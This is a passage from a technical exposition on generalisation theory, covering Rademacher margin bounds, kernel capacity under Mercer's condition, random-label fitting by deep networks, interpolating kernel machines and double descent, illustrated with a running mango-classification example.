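The perceptron had the lower bound on all ten digits, but the support vector machine had the lower measured error on five of them and the higher on only one, so the bounds were a poor guide to which method would make fewer errors here. The perceptron's guarantee also weakens the case for maximising the margin, because it depends only on the existence of a boundary with a wide margin, and the perceptron doesn't try to find the widest. Graepel and colleagues concluded that provable error doesn't single out the support vector machine's solution.

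### The bound from Rademacher complexity

Most textbooks now derive margin bounds from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs. For a class F and a sample x₁, …, xₙ, let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1. The Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can match random labels on the sample. A single fixed function scores 0 on average, while a class that can produce every labelling of the sample gets the maximum score of 1. Koltchinskii proposed penalties of this kind in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* because, unlike penalties based on VC dimension, they depend on the data.

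Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, gave the margin bound in close to its present form. For a fixed margin γ and the class F of functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, the derivation has five steps.

The loss that counts errors is hard to analyse because it jumps from 1 to 0 when the margin passes zero. The ramp loss φ is instead 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never below the error-counting loss, so its expected value is at least R(f). It is also at most 1 for margins below γ and 0 otherwise, so its average on the sample is at most the empirical margin error R̂_γ(f), the share of training examples with a margin below γ.

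The largest difference between expected and average ramp loss, over all f in F, changes by at most 1/n when one training example is replaced. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, the largest difference exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

**Symmetrisation** bounds the mean by twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. The proof compares the sample with a ghost sample and swaps paired points between them by coin toss, as in the VC proof. Each of the two samples contributes one Rademacher term, which gives the factor of two.

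**Contraction.** The ramp's slope is never steeper than 1/γ, so applying the ramp to a class of functions multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. With every sign but the first fixed, averaging over the first sign gives half the maximum of φ(f) − φ(g) + A(f) + A(g) over pairs f and g in F, where φ(f) and φ(g) are the losses on the first example and A collects the remaining terms. The difference φ(f) − φ(g) is at most 1/γ times the absolute difference between the two margins. Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so the maximum is the same without the absolute value. This gives the original expression with the first example's ramp loss replaced by its margin divided by γ. Repeating the step for each example removes the ramp, and the labels then drop out because a random sign times yᵢ is still a random sign.

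The remaining step is to bound Rad(F), the complexity of F itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of w·(Σ σᵢxᵢ) over all w of length at most B is B‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖. The average squared length of the random sum is Σ ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR², so the sum's average length is at most R√n. Multiplying by B and dividing by n gives Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n.

Together, the steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F,

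R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + 2BR/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The leading term in Bartlett and Mendelson is 4BR/(γ√n), because they define the complexity with an absolute value and their contraction lemma introduces another factor of two.

For B = R = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the middle term is 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.20, and at δ = 0.05 the last term adds 0.012. At γ = 0.01 the middle term is 2.0, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the middle term to 0.10 at that margin would take four million examples. None of these figures depends on the number of dimensions. The VC bound can be better in few dimensions, though. For the buyer's ten measurements per mango, it gave an allowance of about 10 points, half of what the margin bound gives at γ = 0.1.

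The bound depends on B, R and γ only through the ratio BR/γ. Doubling w doubles both the limit B and every margin, so scaling up a classifier's scores doesn't improve its bound.

The bound as stated also requires the buyer to fix γ in advance, and picking the best γ afterwards would repeat the mistake in the radius–margin argument. The buyer can instead list the hundred values 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00 beforehand and give each a hundredth of δ, which raises the confidence term only from 1.2 to 1.9 points. Suppose the buyer's classifier then has the following margin errors.

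| γ | Share of examples with margin below γ | Complexity term | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 40 points | 44.9% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 20 points | 26.9% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 10 points | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 5 points | 51.9% |

The bound is tightest at γ = 0.2, although an eighth of the sample has a smaller margin. The bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so a few mangoes with low margins loosen it only slightly.

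### The dispute over boosting

The difference between the smallest margin and the whole distribution mattered in a dispute about boosting. A boosting algorithm builds a classifier round by round as a weighted vote of simple rules, such as small decision trees. Its test error often kept falling long after the vote fitted the training data perfectly, even though every round added another rule. In 1998, Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee offered an explanation based on margins. The margin of a vote is the share of the weight behind the correct label minus the share behind the wrong one, and later rounds tend to increase it. Their bound depends on these margins and on the complexity of the simple rules, but not on the number of rounds.

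Bartlett and Mendelson show that the weighted averages of functions in a class have the same Rademacher complexity as the class itself, because an average cannot match a pattern of signs better than the best single function in it.

In 1999 Leo Breiman tested whether margins explain boosting's test error, using arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that maximises the smallest margin. With trees that had the same number of leaves, arc-gv produced larger minimum margins than AdaBoost, the standard algorithm. If margins were the explanation, arc-gv's test error should have been lower, but it was generally higher.

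Lev Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, and therefore more complex, despite having the same number of leaves. They repeated the comparison with single-split trees, which all have the same depth. Arc-gv again had the larger minimum margin and the higher test error, but its margins on most examples were smaller than AdaBoost's. This result is compatible with the bound, which depends on the share of examples with margins below each γ, but it counts against the simpler idea that raising the minimum margin lowers the error.

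### How tight margin bounds are

The Rademacher bound shrinks like 1/(γ√n) however well the classifier fits. In 1999, Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved a faster rate for the case where every training example has a margin of at least γ. With R = 1, their bound is of order (ln n)²/(γ²n). For γ = 0.1 and a million examples, 1/(γ√n) is 0.01 and 1/(γ²n) is 0.0001, so the difference can be large even after including the logarithms and unknown constants.

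Grønlund and colleagues proved an upper bound that covers both cases, and nearly matched it with a lower bound. Five years later, Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the remaining gap. Write L for the margin error R̂_γ(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every boundary through the origin and every γ between 1/√n and 1,

R(f) ≤ L + c · ( √( L · ( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

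where c is a constant. If L = 0 the square root vanishes and the fast rate remains. If L is a fixed share of the sample, the square root dominates and gives the rate of the Rademacher bound. The improvement over the 2020 result is at most a factor of about √(ln n / ln(e/L)), which is only 1.5 for 10,000 examples and a margin error of 5%. Larsen and Schalburg grant that some might call it small.

Larsen and Schalburg's proof, like the 2020 proof by Grønlund and colleagues, shows why a margin can replace dimension. It randomly projects the data and the weight vector into k dimensions, where k is about 1/γ² times a logarithm, and rounds the projected weights to a grid. For most examples this changes the score by less than γ/2, so an example with a margin of γ usually keeps its label. The number of grid points is exponential in k but doesn't depend on the original dimension, so the union bound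 only has to cover a finite class of that size. The 2020 proof added up the rounding errors on the sample and on the distribution. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that the two largely cancel, because a rounding that distorts one distorts the other by a similar amount.

The matching lower bound states that, for suitable γ and n, some distribution has a constant probability of producing a boundary whose risk exceeds its margin error by the amount in the upper bound, up to a constant. No bound that uses only γ, R, n and the margin error can therefore have a better rate. The constant c has no stated value, so neither theorem gives a numerical bound on a particular classifier's risk. On easier data the risk can be far lower, as the digit experiments showed.

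A different algorithm would not help much in the worst case either. Grønlund and colleagues proved that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some boundary has margin γ on all but a fraction τ of the sample, but with probability at least 1/100 the algorithm's risk exceeds τ by at least the order of R²/(γ²n) + √(τR²/(γ²n)).

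## Mercer's condition and the capacity of kernel classes, 1909–2005

The margin bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a support vector machine can work in a space with infinitely many. It doesn't need to store the infinitely many coordinates of each point, because training and prediction use only the inner products between points. A kernel K(x,y) computes these directly from the original measurements.

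For two mangoes x and y with two measurements each, let K(x,y) = (x·y)². Expanding the square gives

x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²,

which is the inner product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same three features of y. The rule that turns x into these features is a feature map, written Φ. A flat boundary in the three features is a curve of degree two in the mango square. With a hundred measurements per mango and a tenth power instead of a square, the feature space has about 43 trillion dimensions, but computing the kernel still takes only a hundred multiplications and a tenth power.

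### Mercer's theorem

Not every function of two inputs is an inner product. For example, if K(x,x) = K(y,y) = 1 and K(x,y) = 2, the squared distance between the feature vectors of x and y would be 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, which is impossible. In 1909, in work on integral equations, James Mercer proved that a condition ruling out such cases guarantees that a feature space exists.

His theorem concerns a function K on pairs of points from a closed interval. K must be continuous and symmetric, so that K(x,y) = K(y,x). It must also be positive semidefinite, which means that for any points x₁, …, xₘ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₘ,

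Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Every inner product meets this last requirement, because the sum is then the squared length of Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ). Mercer's theorem gives the converse. Let T be the operator that turns a function f into ∫K(x,y)f(y)dy. There are orthonormal functions φ₁, φ₂, … and numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with Tφᵢ = λᵢφᵢ, and

K(x,y) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(y).

The series converges absolutely and uniformly. The φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Taking √λᵢφᵢ(x) as the i-th feature of x gives a feature map, possibly with infinitely many features.

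Learning theory uses a later version of Mercer's theorem, in which x ranges over a compact set and a probability distribution weights the integral. The eigenvalues then depend on the distribution of x, although the kernel doesn't. Their sum is the average of K(x,x) over that distribution.

Some early work on kernel bounds relied on the claim that a single upper limit holds for all of a kernel's eigenfunctions, which isn't part of Mercer's theorem. Guo, Bartlett and colleagues (2002), in *Covering Numbers for Support Vector Machines*, report that Steve Smale found a counterexample. They knew of no kernel in practical use for which the claim fails, and the proofs could be repaired.

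### The RKHS norm and the representer theorem

A kernel machine gives x the score f(x) = w·Φ(x). The functions of this form make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. If f is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ,x), then

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ,xⱼ) = αᵀKα,

where K now also stands for the n-by-n table of similarities between training examples, known as the Gram matrix.

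If f = Σ aᵢφᵢ in the eigenfunctions of Mercer's expansion, then ‖f‖² = Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, so components with small eigenvalues add more to the norm for the same coefficient. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−σ²‖x − y‖²), these are typically the components that oscillate quickly, so a function with a small norm is smooth.

The norm also limits how much the score can differ between two mangoes:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( K(x,x) − 2K(x,y) + K(y,y) ).

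Suppose two mangoes, x and y, have K(x,x) = K(y,y) = 1 and K(x,y) = 0.98. The distance between them in feature space is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, so a function with norm 2 can't give them scores more than 0.4 apart. To score one +1 and the other −1, a function must have a norm of at least 10.

The representer theorem makes it possible to search this space on a computer. Suppose training minimises a loss that depends only on the scores of the training examples, plus a penalty that strictly increases with ‖f‖. Then every minimiser has the form f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ,x), with one coefficient per training example. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved an early version for squared loss around 1970, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Alex Smola generalised it in 2001.

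The proof splits w into a combination of Φ(x₁), …, Φ(xₙ) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part doesn't affect any training score, but it lengthens w. Removing it leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the penalty, so it must be zero in any minimiser. The buyer with 10,000 mangoes therefore needs to find only 10,000 numbers, even if the feature space is infinite-dimensional.

### What Mercer's condition guarantees

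Besides providing a feature space, positive semidefiniteness keeps the training problem convex. In the form that Steinwart (2002), in *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent*, gives for the soft-margin machine, training maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ − ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼK(xᵢ,xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ yᵢαᵢ = 0,

where C is the penalty on examples that fall short of the margin. (The previous section called it λ, which now stands for eigenvalues.) Since the double sum is never negative, the objective is concave and every local maximum is a global one. With a similarity function that isn't positive semidefinite, the objective can curve upward in some directions, and an algorithm may stop at a local maximum that isn't the best.

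Mercer's condition does not determine how well a learner using the kernel will generalise. The constant kernel K(x,y) = 1 is positive semidefinite, but it maps all inputs to the same point, and Steinwart points out that a support vector machine can't learn with it.

The kernel at the other extreme equals 1 when x and y are the same mango and 0 otherwise. It isn't continuous, so Mercer's theorem doesn't cover it, but it is positive semidefinite and so has a feature map. On any finite set of distinct points, a narrow enough Gaussian comes as close to it as we like. Under this kernel, the function with the smallest norm that fits the labels gives every tasted mango its own label and every other mango a score of zero. This function is the memorised list again, even though the training problem is convex and the algorithm finds its global optimum.

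VC dimension doesn't help distinguish good kernels from bad ones here. In *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*, Steinwart (2001) showed that the Gaussian kernel can separate any finite set of distinct points under any labelling, with a boundary at almost the same distance from every point. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite at every width.

Evgeniou and Pontil (1999) point out in *A note on the generalization performance of kernel classifiers with margin* that limiting the norm doesn't change this. VC dimension depends only on the signs of the scores, and scaling a function down lowers its norm without changing any sign. A useful measure of capacity must depend on the size of the scores, as the fat-shattering dimension and Rademacher complexity do.

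### The trace bound

For the class of functions with RKHS norm at most B,

Rad ≤ (B/n) √(trace K),

where trace K is the sum of K(xᵢ,xᵢ) over the sample. Bartlett and Mendelson proved this in the same way as the linear bound, with Φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. The squared length of Φ(xᵢ) is K(xᵢ,xᵢ), so the trace replaces the sum of the squared lengths of the points.

If K(x,x) = 1 for every x, as with the Gaussian kernel, the trace is n and the bound is B/√n. The complexity term in the margin bound is then 2B/(γ√n).

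The similarities between different mangoes have dropped out. For the same B, the bound is the same for the constant kernel, the memorising kernel and a Gaussian of any width. What differs is the norm that a function needs in order to fit the labels. If the Gram matrix is invertible, the smallest function that gives every training example a score equal to its label has

‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y is the list of labels, each +1 or −1.

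### Two clusters of mangoes

Suppose the buyer's 10,000 mangoes form two clusters of 5,000. Each mango has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the others in its cluster and 0 to those in the other cluster.

This Gram matrix has two large eigenvalues of 2,500.5, one for each cluster. Each one's eigenvector is constant on its own cluster and zero on the other. The remaining 9,998 eigenvalues are all 0.5. To compute yᵀK⁻¹y, we split the labels into components along the eigenvectors, divide the squared length of each component by its eigenvalue, and add the results.

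If one cluster is all good and the other all bad, the label vector lies entirely in the two large directions. Its squared length is 10,000, so the squared norm is 10,000/2,500.5, or about 4. If the labels come from coin tosses, on average only 2 of that 10,000 lies in the large directions. The remaining 9,998 is divided by 0.5, which gives a squared norm of about 20,000.

The table also includes a case in between, where the labels follow the clusters except for 50 wrong labels in each cluster. All three functions fit their labels exactly, so they have no margin errors at γ = 1. The last column uses δ = 0.05 and, for the moment, assumes that the buyer set B in advance.

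| Labels | Squared norm | B/√n | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clusters | 4 | 0.02 | 5.2% |
| Follow the clusters, 100 wrong | 796 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Random | 20,000 | 1.41 | 284% |

Every row has the same kernel, sample and number of training errors. A vacuous bound is appropriate for the random labels, because any rule has a true risk of 50% on them.

In the middle row, the bound is high because the function fits the 100 wrong labels. The buyer could instead use the function with norm 2 that fits the clusters and misclassifies those mangoes. Its margin error is 1%, and its bound is 1% + 4% + 1.2% = 6.2%.

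### Choosing the norm after training

In practice nobody sets B in advance. Evgeniou and Pontil note that the user of a support vector machine chooses the penalty before training and learns the norm of the solution only afterwards. As with the margin γ, the buyer can list values of B beforehand, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, divide δ among them, and later use the smallest one that is at least ‖f‖. For n = 10,000, dividing δ this way raises the confidence term from 1.2 to 1.6 points. Larger values aren't worth listing, because at γ = 1 the bound is vacuous for any B above 50.

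Rounding the norm up to the next value on the list can also nearly double the complexity term. Spacing the values 10% apart instead of doubling them reduces this loss. About 45 values then cover the same range, and the confidence term is 1.8 points.

Two older theorems by Bartlett, which Evgeniou and Pontil compare, show the same loosening of the bound when any norm is allowed. Allowing any norm replaces ln(4/δ) with ln(8‖f‖/δ), a small change, but it also halves the scale at which the fat-shattering dimension is measured. The upper limit on that dimension grows as the inverse square of the scale, so halving the scale can make the limit four times as large. Evgeniou and Pontil considered both theorems too loose for practical use, including for choosing the penalty.

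### Capacity from eigenvalues

The trace is n times the average eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, so the trace bound does not depend on how the eigenvalues are spread. A kernel with a few large eigenvalues can have the same trace as a kernel with thousands of equal ones, but its function class is much simpler, because functions of limited norm can have only tiny components along most of its eigenfunctions.

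Williamson, Smola and Schölkopf, in *Generalization performance of regularization networks and support vector machines via entropy numbers*, used this to bound covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to come within ε of every function in the class. They treated the class as the image of a ball under a linear operator, and the kernel's eigenvalues determine how strongly that operator shrinks the ball in each direction.

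Guo and colleagues turned the result into a formula that is easier to calculate. It uses the effective dimension of the class, which is roughly the number of leading eigenfunctions that matter at accuracy ε. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel fall so fast that this dimension was only 13 in their example, even for a very small ε. Widening the Gaussian lowers the dimension further. Earlier bounds for support vector machines depended on the kernel only through the margin and the radius of the data.

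Mendelson (2003), in *On the Performance of Kernel Classes*, obtained sharp results for Rademacher complexity by considering only part of the class at a time. Take the functions with norm at most 1 whose average squared value over the distribution is at most r. Their expected Rademacher complexity is at most

√( (2/n) Σ min(r, λᵢ) ),

and under mild conditions this is the best possible bound up to a constant. When r is large, the sum is the total of the eigenvalues and the formula reduces to the trace bound, apart from a factor of √2. When r is small, each large eigenvalue counts only as r.

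Suppose one kernel has a thousand eigenvalues of 0.001 and another has eigenvalues ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Both sets add up to 1. For r = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.014 for the first kernel and 0.0015 for the second.

The restriction to small functions is useful because training doesn't end at an arbitrary member of the class. With a suitable loss, such as squared loss, a function whose average loss is close to the lowest in the class must also be close to the best function itself. Only the complexity of that neighbourhood then matters. In 2005, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, used this argument to show that the excess loss of the trained function over the best one in the class is, up to a constant and a small confidence term, at most

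min over h of ( h/n + √( (1/n) Σ_{i>h} λ̂ᵢ ) ),

where the λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix divided by n, in decreasing order. The analyst pays 1/n for each of the h largest eigenvalues and the slower square-root rate for the rest. At worst the result is of order 1/√n, but if the eigenvalues fall exponentially it is of order (ln n)/n. For eigenvalues ½, ¼, ⅛, … and n = 10,000, the minimum is 0.0013, compared with 0.01 at h = 0.

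In the two-cluster example, setting h = 2 removes the two large eigenvalues, but the other 9,998 make up half of the trace, so the expression falls only from 0.01 to 0.0073. The constant in front has no stated value, so the theorem shows how quickly the excess loss can fall but doesn't give a numerical guarantee for a particular model. It also bounds the loss only relative to the best function in the class, which may itself be poor.

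### Universal kernels

A kernel is universal if functions in its RKHS can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a compact set. Steinwart introduced this definition in 2001 and proved that the Gaussian kernel is universal. A kernel of the form g(x·y) is also universal if every coefficient in the Taylor series of g is positive, as with exp(x·y). A polynomial kernel of fixed degree isn't universal, and Steinwart showed that support vector machines with polynomial kernels can do arbitrarily badly even on simple problems without noise.

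With a universal kernel, the class contains good approximations to the best possible rule, but it also contains functions that fit any noise in the labels. Whether training finds a good one depends on the penalty C. For data in d dimensions and a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, Steinwart's 2002 paper proved that the choice

C = n^(β−1), with 0 < β < 1/d,

makes the soft-margin machine universally consistent. This means that, for every distribution, its risk converges in probability to the lowest risk that any rule could achieve.

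A bound on the norm explains why such a choice can work. Training minimises ‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the shortfall of example i. Setting w and b to zero gives every example a shortfall of 1 and makes the objective Cn, so the solution has ‖w‖² ≤ Cn = n^β. For the buyer's two measurements, β = 0.4 is allowed. With 10,000 mangoes the squared norm is then at most 40, so B/√n is at most 0.063. As n grows, the bound on the norm increases indefinitely, which allows better and better approximations, while B/√n still falls to zero. Steinwart's own proof uses covering numbers, which give rise to the condition β < 1/d.

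Universal consistency gives no guarantee at any particular sample size. Steinwart cites a theorem about sequences of numbers that start at 1/16 or less and fall to zero, however slowly. For every such sequence and every classifier, there is a distribution on which the classifier's expected risk is not below the sequence at any sample size, even though some rule predicts that distribution perfectly. A guaranteed rate of convergence therefore requires restricting the distributions. The nearest-neighbour method is also universally consistent if the number of neighbours grows at a suitable rate, so universal consistency is not a reason to prefer kernels over other methods.

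### The kernel must be fixed before the sample is seen

The kernel bounds above all assume that the analyst fixed the kernel before seeing the sample. An example shows what happens otherwise. Let the 10,000 labels be coin tosses, and let h be the memorised list, which gives each tasted mango its own label and every other mango +1. After tasting, the buyer defines the kernel

K(x,y) = h(x)h(y).

The kernel is positive semidefinite, with h(x) as its only feature, and K(x,x) = 1. The function h has a norm of 1 and a margin of 1 on every training example, so the margin bound would put the risk at no more than 0 + 2 + 1.2 = 3.2%, but the true risk is 50%. The trace bound is correct for this kernel, but the margin bound does not apply because the buyer built the class from the labels, as with the class containing only the best-fitting cubic.

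An analyst can choose from a list of kernels written down in advance and still have a valid bound by dividing δ among them. Trying 100 Gaussian widths loosens the bound no more than trying 100 margins did. Bartlett and colleagues suggested using the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix as a heuristic for choosing a kernel, but their theorem covers one kernel at a time, so a guarantee for the chosen kernel needs the same kind of correction. For an infinite family of kernels, a union bound over a finite list no longer works, and the analyst has to bound the capacity of the whole family.

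Deep networks learn their features from the training labels, so a kernel taken from a trained network depends on those labels. One example is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how small changes in the weights affect the outputs for each. Using such a kernel to evaluate the bound on the same training data breaks the assumption that the kernel was chosen independently of the data.

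## Random labels and perfect fits, 2016–2023

A bound based only on the capacity of a function class allows the same gap between training and test error whatever labels the training examples have. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested what this means for deep networks by training them on images with random labels, which no rule can predict better than guessing, and comparing the results with training on the true labels.

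### The random-label experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image). They also trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. For the random-label runs, they drew a class at random for every training image and left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged.

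They also switched regularisers on and off. These methods are meant to keep a model from fitting noise, and include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images. The MLPs used only weight decay.

| Network | Test error, true labels, regularisers on | Test error, true labels, regularisers off | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
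| Inception | 11.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 18.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 46.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 49.6% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Without regularisers, all four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. Test error after training on random labels was about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

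Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. So at intermediate levels, a network could memorise the wrong labels and still learn from the right ones.

Regularisers helped, but on CIFAR-10 they lowered the test error by at most about 5 points, while replacing the three-layer MLP with Inception lowered it by 33. They mattered more on ImageNet, where switching them all off raised the error from 22% to 40%. Even with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, Inception V3 fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. But AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, so the experiment doesn't show that regularised AlexNet has a high capacity.

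### From random labels to Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity is based on a similar experiment. It is the best match to coin-toss labels that a class of models can achieve, averaged over the tosses, where 1 is a perfect match. For models that output +1 or −1, the error-counting loss is (1 − yf(x))/2, which halves the complexity. Symmetrisation then doubles it, so the two factors cancel and the allowance is the Rademacher complexity plus a small confidence term. If the complexity is near 1, the allowance is near 100 percentage points.

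Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels perfectly using ordinary training, which counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express.

A single random labelling is strong evidence about the average. Changing one sign alters the best match by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With 50,000 images, the probability that one labelling's best match exceeds the average by more than 0.02 is at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A perfect fit to one set of coin-toss labels would therefore be strong evidence for a complexity above 0.98. The experiment used ten classes instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues expect related two-class problems to give the same result.

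They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights. The proof projects the points onto a line where no two coincide, sorts them, and gives each point a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The first point's score depends only on the first unit's output weight, the second point's score on the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time.

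The experiment also counts against uniform stability, the property that replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any input. Uniform stability guarantees a small gap between training and test error whatever the labels are. The gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so training these networks to a perfect fit can't have been uniformly stable enough to give a useful bound.

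### Kernel machines that fit noise

Kernel methods, like deep networks, can also predict well after a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exactly with an unregularised kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) then studied kernel machines that fit their training data exactly, using six real and two synthetic datasets. These machines had the best or close to the best test error on every dataset, and stopping training early helped little or not at all.

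The mangoes in two clusters show how this can happen. With 100 of the 10,000 labels wrong, the margin bound for the smallest function that fits every label was 58%. A new mango has a similarity of 0.5 to every tasted mango in its cluster, so the function gives it a score of 0.98 with the sign of the cluster's majority label and predicts that label. If new labels are also wrong 1% of the time, the function's risk is 1%, the lowest possible. It fits each wrong label through the extra similarity that a mango has to itself, which doesn't affect new mangoes.

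More mangoes don't help the bound. With the share of wrong labels fixed, the squared norm grows in proportion to n, so B/√n stays near 0.28. For Gaussian kernels Belkin and colleagues proved something stronger. If the labels are noisy, then with high probability any function that fits them all, with a fixed margin on a fixed share of the examples, has a norm of at least

A · exp(a · n^(1/d)),

where A and a are positive constants and d is the number of measurements.

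The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension. Fitting noisy labels with a margin keeps the gap between training and test error above some positive constant, and such a gap is possible only if the fat-shattering dimension is at least proportional to n. For Gaussian-kernel functions with norm at most B, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most of order (ln(B/γ))^d, so B must grow at least exponentially in n^(1/d). Most kernel bounds increase as a power of the norm and therefore diverge as n grows.

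The theorem is weak in high dimensions, though. For d = 50, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.20 to 1.32 as n goes from 10,000 to a million. The measured norms are better evidence there. On a 50-dimensional synthetic dataset with two well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%.

Belkin and colleagues also compared the Gaussian kernel with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), which has a sharp peak where x = y. Fitting random MNIST labels instead of the true ones raised the number of passes through the data from 4 to 7 for the Laplacian kernel and from 20 to 873 for the Gaussian. The two kernels had very similar test errors when trained on the true labels, so how easily a kernel fitted noise was a poor predictor of how well it generalised.

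### A floor under the generalisation gap

Suppose label noise makes q the lowest risk any rule can achieve. A model that fits every training label has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q at every sample size. No valid upper bound on the gap can be less than q.

A uniform-convergence bound for a class of fixed, finite capacity shrinks to zero as the sample size grows, so no such class can keep fitting noisy labels perfectly. The argument doesn't apply if the labels have no noise, which might be nearly true of clean image collections. Belkin and colleagues therefore added label noise to real datasets, and the interpolating machines lost about as much accuracy as an optimal classifier would.

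Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude from the floor that bounds for such models must be vacuous. That goes too far if "vacuous" means exceeding the largest possible error, because a bound of 3% would still be useful when q = 1%. Useful bounds become harder to obtain as the noise grows. Suppose coin tosses replace 80% of the labels in an otherwise noiseless two-class problem. The lowest possible risk is then 40% and guessing has a risk of 50%, so a bound 1.25 times the true risk is no better than guessing. The kernel machines still performed well above chance at this noise level.

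Some interpolating rules have a good guarantee. Belkin and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbour rule fits its training data perfectly, yet with enough data its risk is at most about twice the lowest possible. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved this bound in 1967 without limiting the rule's capacity.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as it starts to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended this curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent.

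Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n examples with p independent standard normal features, and let the labels be pure noise with variance 1, so that the best prediction is always zero. Fit the labels by least squares, choosing the shortest weight vector if several fit equally well. The expected squared distance of a new prediction from zero is

p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

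| Features p, with n = 100 | Expected excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

When the number of features p is close to the number of training examples n, the model has almost no freedom in how it fits the noise, and the fit often requires very large weights. When p is much larger than n, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise across all the features, so that each absorbs only a little.

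More data can therefore make a fixed model worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows. In this case, with 200 features, going from 100 to 190 training examples raises the excess error from 1 to 21.

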